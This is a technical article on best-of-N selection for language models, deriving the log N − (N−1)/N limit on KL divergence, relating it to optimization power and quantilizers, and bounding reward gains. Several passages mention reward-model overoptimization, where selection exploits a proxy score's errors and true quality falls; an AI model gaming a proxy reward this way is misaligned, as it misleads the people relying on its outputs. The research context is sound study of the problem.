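# Best-of-N selection and the logarithmic limit on what selection alone can add

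## Samplers, selectors and how optimization is counted in bits

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better outputs from a random generator. The generator produces N candidates, and a scoring rule picks the one with the highest score. Engineers use it most with language models, which write text piece by piece and can answer the same question differently each time. The method takes computing time but needs no training. Its returns shrink quickly, because N draws can shift the distribution of outputs by at most log N − (N−1)/N nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A million draws therefore shift it by fewer than 19 bits.

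Almost anything with some randomness can serve as the generator, such as a language model that writes plans, a program that shuffles the parts of a design, or a person brainstorming. The mathematics depends only on how much probability the generator gives to each possible output. That set of probabilities is the proposal distribution, which machine-learning papers also call the base model or reference policy. The selector picks one of the candidates. It may be a formula, a person, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human ratings.

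The selector can use any objective that ranks candidates. For example, switching from the shortest answer to the most persuasive one means changing the scoring rule while leaving the generator alone. This flexibility makes the method interesting beyond engineering, because it seems to offer a way to turn a passive predictor into something that pursues any chosen goal.

### The procedure

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard definition, which comes to three steps:

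1. Draw N candidates from the proposal distribution, each independently of the others.
2. Score every candidate with the selector.
3. Output the candidate with the highest score and throw the rest away.

The selector picks a candidate without editing it, so if the generator gives a plan a probability of zero, no value of N will produce it. The selector also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all or taking their logarithms doesn't change which candidate wins. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) relied on this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* when they rescaled their reward models after running their experiments, because the change could not affect any best-of-N result.

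Suppose a generator answers a question correctly one time in four, and a selector can always tell a right answer from a wrong one. With two draws, the output is wrong only if both candidates are wrong, which happens with probability (3/4)² = 9/16. The chance of a right answer rises from 25% to 7/16, about 44%. With sixteen draws, it is 99%.

### KL divergence, in nats and bits

How far has selection moved the generator's behavior? The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible output, divide its new probability by its old one and take the logarithm. Then average those logarithms, weighting each output by its new probability. With p for the old distribution and q for the new one:

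KL = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

The two-draw example has only two outcomes. The right answer is now 7/4 times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of 7/4 is 0.560. The wrong answer is now 3/4 as likely as before, and the logarithm of 3/4 is −0.288. The average is 7/16 × 0.560 − 9/16 × 0.288, or about 0.083.

Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.083 nats is 0.12 bits. Machine-learning papers mostly use nats, while the essays on optimization discussed below use bits.

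Sixteen draws bring the divergence in this example to 1.90 bits. More draws can add little, because the divergence cannot exceed log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the value for a generator that is always right.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If the new distribution never gives the wrong answer, its divergence from the old one is 2 bits, but the old distribution's divergence from the new one is infinite, because the old one often gives answers that the new one never does. For selection, the relevant quantity is always the new distribution's divergence from the proposal distribution.

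### Yudkowsky's optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a second way of counting. He wanted to measure how strongly a mind, or a process such as natural selection, steers the world toward what it favors. His example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla. Nearly all arrangements of its atoms would not be a car, and most of those that would be a vehicle would be a worse one. Arrangements as good as the Corolla are therefore a very small fraction of the possibilities, and the smallness of that fraction can serve as the measure of how strongly its designers optimized.

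To compute it, take the outcome that actually occurred and collect every possible outcome that ranks at least as high. Add up the probability that those outcomes would have had without any optimization, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂ P(an unoptimized outcome does at least as well)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) works through an example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which a process achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst none. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, explains each bit as a halving of the remaining probability, so an outcome at the 50th percentile has one bit and one at the 75th has two.

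When outcomes tie, the bit count depends on the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high, including the ties. For example, if we rank the eight possible sequences of three coin flips by number of heads, three heads scores 3 bits because one sequence in eight has three heads. Two heads scores 1 bit because four of the eight sequences have two heads or more.

A one-in-a-thousand result corresponds to about 10 bits and a one-in-a-million result to about 20 (more precisely, 19.93). Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), explains that logarithms make very large numbers easier to handle. For example, someone reordering the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to match a play by Shakespeare.

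The measure leaves out effort. A reader commenting on *Optimization* objected that if nobody counts the evaluations, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's post had already partly addressed this by treating optimization power as a measure of results, and intelligence as that power divided by the resources used. The objection matters for best-of-N, which is close to a random version of exhaustive search. The bits measure how high the output ranks, and N measures the effort used to find it.

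The bit count also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for the size of these differences but does not arrive at a measure that works. The omission matters less for best-of-N, because the selector uses only the ranking, but the bit count still doesn't show how valuable an output is.

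Both measures need a baseline. People disagree about which baseline counts as "unoptimized", but the proposal distribution is the natural choice if the question is only what a selector does.

### Keeping the top fraction

Yudkowsky's measure scores a single outcome, and KL divergence compares two whole distributions. One simple kind of selection ties them together. Rank all possible outputs, keep only the top ones, whose total probability under the proposal distribution is w, and discard everything else. Each surviving output keeps its share relative to the other survivors, so its probability goes from p(x) to p(x)/w. Every survivor has therefore become exactly 1/w times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is log(1/w) for all of them, and the average of a constant is the constant:

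KL = log(1/w)

In the earlier example of eight equally likely outcomes, keeping only the top two raises the probability of each from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so the divergence is 2 bits. This is also the optimization power of the second-best outcome. In general, the divergence equals the optimization power of the lowest-ranked output kept. It is 1 bit when we keep the top half, 3.3 bits for the top tenth, and just under 20 bits for the top millionth.

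The derivation doesn't assume that the surviving outputs are good. Keeping the *worst* tenth also gives a divergence of 3.3 bits. KL divergence measures how hard someone has filtered, but whether the filtering helped depends on the selector. Gao and colleagues make the same point about changes to a language model in general: some increase the divergence without improving the score, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter behavior a great deal.

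The two measures also differ in how they count luck. A random pick from the eight outcomes, with no selection, has an average optimization power of 1.09 bits because some picks land near the top by chance. Its KL divergence is zero because the distribution has not changed. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of what selection added.

Getting one output from the top fraction w of a distribution takes 1/w random draws on average, so 20 bits of selection take about a million draws. In the AI-safety literature, a system that returns a random output from the top fraction of a trusted distribution is called a quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building one by sampling a language model repeatedly and returning the top result, but concludes that this gains only a few bits and that using a bigger model trained for longer is more worthwhile.

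Taking the best of N draws is only roughly the same as sampling from the top 1/N of the distribution. The best of ten draws falls outside the top tenth about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), because all ten can miss it. Since best-of-N has no sharp cutoff at the top 1/N, it shifts the distribution by somewhat less than log N.

### Where best-of-N came from in language models

Researchers training language models from human feedback first used best-of-N selection because it needed less compute than reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that it produces highly scored outputs more often. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes training models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. As an alternative, the researchers drew N summaries from a model that had only learned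 to imitate human-written ones, scored them with a reward model and kept the top scorer. They accurately described the result as a mildly optimized policy. They used values of N from 8 to 512 and calculated divergences of 1.2 to 5.2 nats, compared with 14 and 18 nats for their final reinforcement learning models.

Even mild optimization can be useful. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, first by having it imitate people who did the task. They then used one reward model in two ways, to pick the best of 64 answers and to train the model further with reinforcement learning. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitating model 68% of the time, but preferred the answers from reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than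 best-of-64 alone.

That comparison between selection and training is not quite fair. Sixty-four attempts use far more computing time per question, and they let the system visit many more websites and judge with hindsight which visits were useful. Nakano and colleagues also note that they had trained the reward model mainly on answers from the imitating model and from best-of-N, which may have made it harder for best-of-N to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

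By April 2022, OpenAI was using best-of-N to study what happens when a selector optimizes a proxy. The selector's score is usually an easily computed stand-in for what people want, and optimizing it too hard can make the outputs worse by people's actual standards. Studying this requires measuring both the average true quality of the outputs and the amount of optimization applied. A post from that month uses KL divergence for the second measurement. It justifies this choice with the identity above, that if someone keeps drawing until a sample lands in a chosen subset, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability.

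Best-of-N suits such studies because the divergence and the average quality are both easy to get. A formula in N gives the divergence, so researchers don't need to inspect the model. They can estimate the average quality from a single pool of samples, reusing it for every N up to the size of the pool. For example, a pool of four samples contains six possible pairs. Best-of-2 picks the top-ranked sample in three of them, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. Averaging the samples' true quality with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 therefore estimates the average quality of best-of-2, with much less noise than running best-of-2 repeatedly.

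According to the same post, best-of-N suits only small amounts of optimization. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats of KL divergence before true quality began to fall, and best-of-N would need around 60,000 draws per answer to match that. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. It remains a sound measure within best-of-N, where only the number of draws varies.

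A good answer from a language model is very rare among random strings of letters, so it has many bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure when random strings are the baseline. But the generator had already made sensible text much more likely than most random strings before the selector scored anything. This leaves the question of how many of those bits the selector can have added.

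## Why picking one of N samples shifts a distribution by at most log N

A selector can only return outputs the generator has drawn, so the logarithmic limit holds however well the selector judges quality. The rough limit, log N, applies to every way of picking one of N draws and takes a few lines to prove. Proving the sharper limit, log N − (N−1)/N, requires an integral for best-of-N and then an argument that no other way of picking produces a larger shift. Logarithms are natural unless the result is in bits.

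### No output becomes more than N times as likely

Suppose a program makes 100 random guesses at a four-digit PIN, and a selector who already knows the PIN picks one of them. The selector can pick the right PIN only if it is among the 100. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so the chance that at least one is right is at most 100 in 10,000. Selection therefore raises the chance of a right answer by at most a factor of 100, from 0.01% to 1%.

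The same reasoning works for any generator. Write p(A) for the probability that a single draw lands in some set of outputs A, and q(A) for the probability that the selected output does. The selected output can be in A only if at least one draw is, and the chance that at least one of N events happens is never more than the sum of their chances:

q(A) ≤ P(at least one draw lands in A) ≤ N · p(A)

Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove this bound in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* for any "selection rule", meaning any way of picking one of the N draws. The rule can compare the whole batch or involve chance.

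When A contains a single output, the inequality bounds that output's likelihood ratio by N. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore at most log N for every output, so its average, the KL divergence, is also at most log N.

The cap on likelihood ratios is stricter than the cap on KL divergence. Suppose the target distribution gives 10% probability to an output the generator produces once in a billion draws, and otherwise follows the generator. Its KL divergence from the generator is only 1.75 nats, because the very large likelihood ratio applies only 10% of the time. Best-of-16 can shift a distribution further than that. But raising a one-in-a-billion output to 10% takes about 105 million draws, even with the best possible selector. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a small number of draws is enough. Block and Polyanskiy found that the number of draws needed to imitate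 a target distribution can grow roughly like e^(KL/ε), where ε is the largest allowed error in the probability of any event.

The cap also limits harm. If the generator produces a disastrous output once in a billion draws, picking one of 1,000 draws returns it at most once in a million selections, even if the selector prefers it to everything else.

With two or more draws, the divergence can't reach log N. It would equal log N only if selection made every output the selector can return exactly N times as likely. Those outputs would then have a total probability of 1/N under the proposal distribution. But sometimes all N draws would miss that set, and the selector would have to return an output outside it.

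### The exact shift for best-of-N

Since only the ranking matters, we can describe each output by its quantile u, the probability that a draw from the proposal distribution scores no higher. The median output has u = 0.5 and the best possible output has u = 1. We assume for now that there are so many outputs, each so unlikely, that no two draws tie. The quantile of a single draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

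The winner's quantile is below u only if the quantiles of all N draws are below u, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating u^N gives the density of the winner's quantile, N·u^(N−1). A single draw's quantile has density 1, so N·u^(N−1) is the likelihood ratio between the winner and a single draw at quantile u.

Picking the best of 16 draws makes the best possible output 16 times as likely, one at the 99th percentile 13.8 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely. The median output becomes 2,048 times less likely. Outputs above about the 83rd percentile become more likely, and those below it become less likely. A single draw lands above that percentile 17% of the time, and the best of 16 does so 95% of the time.

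Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winner's density gives the KL divergence:

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log( N·u^(N−1) ) du

= log N + (N−1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du

The integral on the last line is the average of log u for the winner. The expression inside it is the derivative of u^N · log u − u^N/N, which goes from 0 at u = 0 to −1/N at u = 1. The integral is therefore −1/N, and

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

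The subtracted term accounts for the selected sample sometimes missing the very top of the ranking. It is half a nat for two draws and approaches one nat as N grows.

| Draws (N) | log N, in nats | log N − (N−1)/N, in nats | log N − (N−1)/N, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 14.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 12.82 | 18.49 |

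Once N is large, doubling N adds about one bit to the shift. A shift of 30 bits would take about 2.9 billion draws, and a shift of 100 bits would take more than 10³⁰.

### Why no other selector does better

Some selection rules move the distribution less than taking the highest score does. Always returning the middle-ranked of three candidates, for example, gives a divergence of 0.13 nats, against 0.43 for the best of three. Always returning the worst candidate gives exactly the same divergence as best-of-N, because it is best-of-N with the scores reversed. Some other rule might still move the distribution further.

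To rule out every alternative, start by tightening the cap on sets. All N draws miss a set A with probability (1 − p(A))^N, so for any selector

q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p(A))^N

In the PIN example this lowers the limit from 1% to 0.995%. Now let A be the top outputs in some ranking, with total probability w. Best-of-N returns an output from A whenever at least one draw is in A, so it reaches the limit exactly. It reaches the limit for the top 10%, the top 1% and every other top set at once. A rule that returned a random candidate from the top 1% whenever there was one would also reach the limit for the top 1%, but would fall short of it for the top 0.1%.

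These caps are the only restrictions on what selection can produce. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) presents a theorem by Artstein on picking one point from a random set. Applied to N draws, it implies that if a distribution satisfies the cap for every set A, some selector can produce it.

The last step is to show that best-of-N has the largest possible KL divergence. For any other selector, let L(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the likelihood ratio for output x, where q is the selector's output distribution and p is the proposal distribution. The average of log L over that selector's outputs is, by definition, its KL divergence from p. Best-of-N, run on the same draws with L as the score, picks the candidate with the highest L from every batch, so the average of log L over its outputs is at least as high as the other selector's.

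Call the output distribution of this best-of-N selector b. Its own divergence from p is the average of log(b/p), which splits into the average of log(q/p), or log L, and the average of log(b/q). The second average is the KL divergence of b from q, which is never negative. Putting the two steps together gives

KL(q from p) ≤ average of log L under b ≤ KL(b from p) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

The final inequality is the integral above when there are no ties. It still holds with ties, because ties only lower the divergence, as the proofs below show.

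The cap on sets also limits how well selection can imitate a chosen target. In *Uniform Race*, Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) consider targets that make no output more than C times as likely as the proposal distribution does. They prove that even the best rule for picking one of N draws has a worst-case error of (1 − 1/C)^N. In the worst case, the target always returns one particular output, which a single draw produces with probability 1/C, and the error is the chance that all N draws miss it. With C = 1,000, the worst-case error is 37% after 1,000 draws and falls to 1% after about 4,600. Their rule achieves the lowest possible worst-case error. It takes the ratio of each candidate's probability under the target to its probability under the proposal, divides that ratio by a random number between 0 and 1, and returns the candidate with the largest result.

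### From an equality to an upper bound

Early papers on best-of-N, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact KL divergence. The April 2022 post from OpenAI described the formula as exact for distributions with no point masses, where no single output has positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition. They build text from a finite vocabulary, so each response they can produce has positive probability and can appear twice in a batch.

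Beirami and colleagues showed in the ICML 2025 version of their paper that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a fair coin with heads scoring higher than tails. Best-of-N returns tails only if all N flips are tails, which has probability 2^(−N). With two flips the divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. With ten flips the divergence is 0.685 nats and the formula gives 1.40. With a million flips the formula gives 12.8 nats, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of heads, from 1/2 to 1.

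The general proof by Beirami and colleagues also represents outputs by quantiles. An output with positive probability covers an interval of quantiles whose width equals that probability. Best-of-N selection can't favor the higher quantiles within the interval because they all stand for the same output, so the output's likelihood ratio is the average of N·u^(N−1) over the interval. Because x·log x is convex (its graph curves upward), its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Each output therefore contributes no more to the divergence than its interval contributes to the integral, and adding up the intervals gives log N − (N−1)/N as an upper bound.

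That proof assumes a finite number of outputs, with no two scoring the same. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, drops both assumptions by using the data processing inequality, a standard result that applying the same operation to samples from two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. For example, rounding the samples can make the two distributions harder to tell apart but never easier.

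To use it, we can treat each candidate as starting from a random number drawn from a continuous distribution. A fixed, non-decreasing function turns the number into a score, so the largest number gets the highest score. A second step turns the score into an output. By the integral above, the distribution of the largest of N such numbers has a divergence of exactly log N − (N−1)/N from that of a single number. Neither step can increase the divergence, so this value is also an upper bound on the divergence between the output distributions.

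The second step may involve chance, so it can handle tied outputs as long as they keep their original proportions after selection, as they do when best-of-N breaks ties at random. If best-of-N instead breaks ties by a second criterion, such as length, the result is a finer ranking, and the bound covers that too. Mroueh also shows when the formula is exact: each score must belong to only one output, and the scores must vary continuously, without jumps or gaps in their distribution.

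The same method gives limits for other measures of difference, not all of them logarithmic. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the selected distribution back to the original, Mroueh's limit is N − 1 − log N. At 1,000 draws this is 992 nats, compared with 5.91 in the usual direction. The reversed limit is so much larger because best-of-N makes low-ranked outputs almost impossible, and the reversed measure weights them by how common they were before selection.

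The correction did little to undermine earlier results. Papers that plotted quality against the formula overstated how far best-of-N had shifted the distribution, so they made it look less efficient than it was. Later theory often needs only the upper bound. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as one step in comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty.

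### When the formula is badly off

As in the coin example, the divergence can never exceed log(1/ε), where ε is the probability under the proposal distribution of the output the selector ranks highest. Beyond about 1/ε draws, the samples usually already include that output, so further draws change little. For a generator with L equally likely outputs, this happens at around N = L.

The divergence can also level off and then rise again as N grows, while the formula rises smoothly. Beirami and colleagues constructed a generator with 200 outputs, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the second best 1 in 1,000 and the third best 1 in 10. With a few dozen draws, best-of-N almost always returns the third best, so the divergence is near log 10, or 2.3 nats. It climbs toward 6.9 nats once N reaches the thousands and the second best starts to appear, and toward 11.5 nats once N passes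 100,000.

How far off can the formula be for a particular generator? Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

2N(N−1) · e^(−H₂), where H₂ = −log Σ p(y)²

H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. Two independent draws are identical with probability Σ p(y)², which equals e^(−H₂). A batch of N contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the gap is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs. If duplicates are very unlikely, the formula is nearly exact.

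With a million equally likely outputs, the gap bound is 0.0005 nats at N = 16. At N = 1,000 the bound is 2 nats, although the real gap is still less than a millionth of a nat. A small bound guarantees that the formula is accurate, but the formula can also be accurate when the bound is large.

The formula is wrong for some ordinary prompts. Beirami and colleagues tested four with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked for the capital of France, three tips for staying healthy, the function of a motherboard, and a yes/no question made from a statement about rain. For the two prompts with the least varied answers, including the one about France, the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. To see why, suppose a model gives one wording 90% of the time and the selector prefers it. No number of draws can then shift the distribution by more than 0.11 nats, while the formula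 gives 2.05 nats at N = 20.

The researchers chose these prompts by hand, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is. Their selector also scored each response by its probability under Gemma. The top-scoring response was therefore the most common one, which makes the divergence level off early. A selector that scored rarer responses higher could have moved the same model further.

A better estimate uses ε, the probability the model gave to the winning response, which is usually easy to compute. Applied to a single output, the cap on sets limits its likelihood ratio to (1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε. Averaging the logarithm of this limit over many winners gives an upper limit on the divergence. The logarithm is close to log(1/ε) for common responses and close to log N for rare ones, which is too high by (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues propose a refined estimator that removes this excess, and it closely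 followed the exact divergence in the examples where they could compute it. They conjecture that it never falls below the true value on average, but have not proved it.

Soft best-of-N can also keep the divergence low. It chooses among the candidates at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. As N grows, its output distribution converges to a fixed distribution that still includes lower-scoring outputs. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) discusses an upper bound on its divergence that approaches β·R_max as N grows, where β sets how strongly the selection favors high scores and R_max is the highest possible score. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 2, the divergence therefore levels off at 2 nats or less, even if the highest-scoring output is extremely rare.

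### Drawing until a candidate is good enough

One can also set a minimum score, rather than a fixed N, and keep drawing until a candidate reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a single draw passes with probability w, this amounts to keeping the top fraction w, so the divergence is again log(1/w), and the method takes 1/w draws on average.

With w = 1/1,000, this gives 6.91 nats for an average of 1,000 draws, one nat more than best-of-1,000. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to a fixed number of draws. Here the procedure keeps drawing until a candidate meets the threshold, so the number of draws is random. Half of the runs finish within 693 draws, but about 5% need more than 3,000.

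The N-fold cap still holds here with the *average* number of draws in place of N. The selected output can be in a set A only if at least one draw lands there. As long as the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far, the expected number of draws in A is the average number of draws times p(A), so the probability that the selected output is in A is at most that product. The divergence is therefore at most the logarithm of the average number of draws, and threshold sampling reaches that limit exactly.

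Few practical systems can run indefinitely, so suppose the sampler stops after 1,000 draws and returns the last one if none has passed. It then picks one of at most 1,000 draws, so the fixed-N limit of 5.91 nats applies again. The actual shift is only 3.71 nats, because all 1,000 draws miss the threshold 37% of the time.

Usually nobody knows w in advance, but the number of draws a run takes, M, can be used to estimate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals log(1/w) on average. A run that succeeds on its first draw gives an estimate of 0, and one that succeeds on its fourth gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83 nats. This is because the term 1/k appears only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1−w)^k, and the sum of (1−w)^k/k over all k is log(1/w).

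### What the proof assumes

The sharper bound needs independent draws. If the two candidates are a coin flip and its opposite, one is always heads, so best-of-2 always returns heads. The divergence is then 0.69 nats, compared with 0.13 for two independent flips. More generally, a sampler could divide the ranking into N equal slices and draw one candidate from each. The winner would always come from the top slice, and the divergence would be exactly log N if there are no ties. It could not be higher, because the proof of the N-fold cap only needs each draw, taken on its own, to follow the proposal distribution. Dependent draws can therefore exceed the sharper bound by less than one nat. Dependence can also hurt, since N copies of the same draw give the selector no real choice.

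The proposal distribution must also stay fixed. If the generator reads its earlier attempts and their scores, later candidates come from a different distribution, and N no longer limits the shift from the original distribution. Engineers often raise a language model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, to get a more varied batch. The bound then applies to the shift from the model at the higher temperature. The shift from the model at its usual setting also depends on the temperature change.

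The log N bound requires the output to be one of the draws. Majority voting on a math problem meets this condition if the draws are the final answers, because at least one attempt gave the winning answer. Averaging doesn't meet it, since the average of two dice rolls can be 3.5, which a single roll never gives, and the KL divergence of the average from a single roll is therefore infinite. An editor who combines the best paragraphs of several drafts also goes beyond selection, and can produce a text that the generator would almost never have written as a single draft.

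The bound applies to one prompt at a time. Beirami and colleagues note that it also holds for the average divergence over any mix of prompts, but the total over many prompts can be much larger. If a system answers 1,000 separate questions with best-of-16, each answer shifts by at most 1.84 nats, while the whole set can shift by up to 1,835. The shifts can also add up in this way when a system selects at every step of a single long plan.

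## How much reward the shift can buy

The logarithmic limit bounds how far selection can move a generator's outputs, but the resulting gain depends on how much those outputs vary in quality. We assume here that the selector scores true quality without error. A later section covers flawed scores.

### How often best-of-N beats a single draw

If no two draws tie, the best of N draws beats one fresh draw from the same generator with probability N/(N+1), because each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. This win rate is 67% for 2 draws, 94% for 16 and 99.9% for 1,000.

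Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper limit when a tie counts as half a win. If the best possible output has probability ε, the win rate also can't exceed 1 − ε/2, because even a selector that always returns that output ties with the fresh draw a fraction ε of the time. This second limit is 75% for a fair coin and 55% for a model that gives its best answer 90% of the time.

In the WebGPT experiment, the limit for the best of 64 answers was 98.5%, but people preferred those answers only 68% of the time. Most of that gap must come from the reward model's errors and from disagreement among the people judging.

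The win rate also doesn't measure how large each win is. Going from 1,000 draws to a million raises it by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though the average score may rise a good deal.

### The best of N normal scores

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, 3.24 for the best of 1,000 and 4.86 for the best of a million. These averages have no simple formula. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page that compares a dozen ways to compute them, recommends numerical integration. It gives an average of only 6.45 for the best of ten billion draws.

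Each additional standard deviation takes far more draws than the last. The best draw averages one standard deviation above the mean with 4 draws, two with about 27, three with about 440, four with about 18,500 and five with about 2 million.

The normal density falls in proportion to e^(−x²/2), so the score that one draw in N exceeds is roughly where x²/2 equals log N. This suggests growth like √(2 log N), and a short argument shows that the average can never be higher than that. Let M be the best of N standard normal scores, X a single score and λ any positive number. Then

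e^(λ·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ N · E[e^(λX)] = N · e^(λ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upward. The second holds because e^(λM) is one of the N positive terms e^(λX₁), …, e^(λX_N) and so cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (log N)/λ + λ/2, and choosing λ = √(2 log N) makes the right-hand side √(2 log N). This bound is loose for small N (2.15 at N = 10, where the true value is 1.54) and tighter for large N (5.26 at N = 1,000,000, where the true value is 4.86).

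### What a nat is worth depends on the spread

These gains are in standard deviations, so the gain in points is proportional to the spread of the generator's scores. If a generator's outputs average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 draws averages about 85. With a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 draws averages 72.5, half the gain for the same 3.6 nats. Reaching 85 with that smaller standard deviation would take about 2.2 million draws and 13.6 nats. If every output had the same score, drawing more would not increase the reward.

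A more varied generator can therefore overtake one that is better on average. On average, a generator with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 gives worse single outputs than one with mean 70 and standard deviation 5, but its best output is better once each generator has at least 28 draws. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes a similar effect within a single generator whose scores are a mixture of two normal distributions. The component with the larger variance dominates the upper tail, so it supplies nearly all the winners once N is large.

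### The square-root law

Mroueh generalizes the normal case to any method that shifts the distribution, including reinforcement learning. The condition is that scores under the proposal distribution are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, with r for the score and μ for its mean, the average of e^(λ(r−μ)) must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. The average score can then rise by at most

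gain ≤ √(2σ²·KL)

The proof resembles the one above, with the KL divergence in place of log N. For any new distribution and any positive λ, λ times the gain is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^(λ(r−μ)) under the proposal distribution. The section after next derives this inequality. So the gain is at most KL/λ + λσ²/2, and this bound is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ.

Substituting the upper bound on best-of-N's divergence gives a gain of at most √(2σ²(log N − (N−1)/N)). For normal scores, this bound is 1.67 standard deviations at N = 10 and 3.44 at N = 1,000, compared with actual gains of 1.54 and 3.24. Doubling the bound takes four times the divergence, which is why halving the spread in the example above made the same gain so much harder to reach.

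Any score with a fixed range is sub-Gaussian. For scores between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, so the gain is at most √(KL/2). For the earlier generator that answers correctly one time in four, selecting the better of two draws shifts the output distribution by 0.083 nats, so the gain can be at most 20.4 percentage points. The actual gain is 18.75 points.

### Lighter and heavier tails

To show how much the tails matter, the table gives the average best score, in standard deviations above the mean, for four score distributions with the same standard deviation. In the power-law case, the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1.

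| Draws (N) | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73 | 4.86 | 13.4 | 155 |

With uniform scores, almost nothing is left to gain after 100 draws, but with exponential scores each doubling of N adds about 0.69 standard deviations, however large N is. For tails of this kind, Mroueh gives a second bound, √(2σ²·KL) + c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls. When the KL divergence is large, the second term dominates, and the gain can grow in proportion to the divergence.

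Power-law scores satisfy neither bound. Once N is large, eight times as many draws roughly double the best score. KL divergence doesn't limit the gain. Replacing the generator's output 1% of the time with a draw from its top trillionth shifts the distribution by only 0.22 nats but raises the average score by about 173 standard deviations. Selection would need a large N to do this, because it can make any output at most N times as likely.

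A classical theorem, which *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) restates, explains why a few cases can represent many distributions. If the rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that limit belongs to one of three families. The uniform distribution leads to the Weibull family, the normal and exponential to the Gumbel, and power laws to the Fréchet.

For language models, the normal column is probably the best guide. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined reward distributions for various prompts and models. The bulk of the scores was often skewed, but the upper tail closely matched that of a normal distribution. The paper uses this to predict the results of large N by fitting only the top scores in a much smaller batch and extrapolating. These were reward-model scores, and true quality could have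 a different tail.

### The best use of a KL budget

Best-of-N gives the highest average score for N draws, since it always keeps the best one, but it doesn't generally give the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the generator. This matters because people often keep the divergence small to preserve the generator's other abilities.

The optimal distribution for a KL budget is the exponentially tilted one. It multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets the strength of the tilt, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

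t(x) = p(x)·e^(βr(x)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) under the proposal distribution p. To see why this is optimal, take any other distribution q and write out its KL divergence from t. Rearranging gives

β · (average score under q) − KL(q from p) = log Z − KL(q from t)

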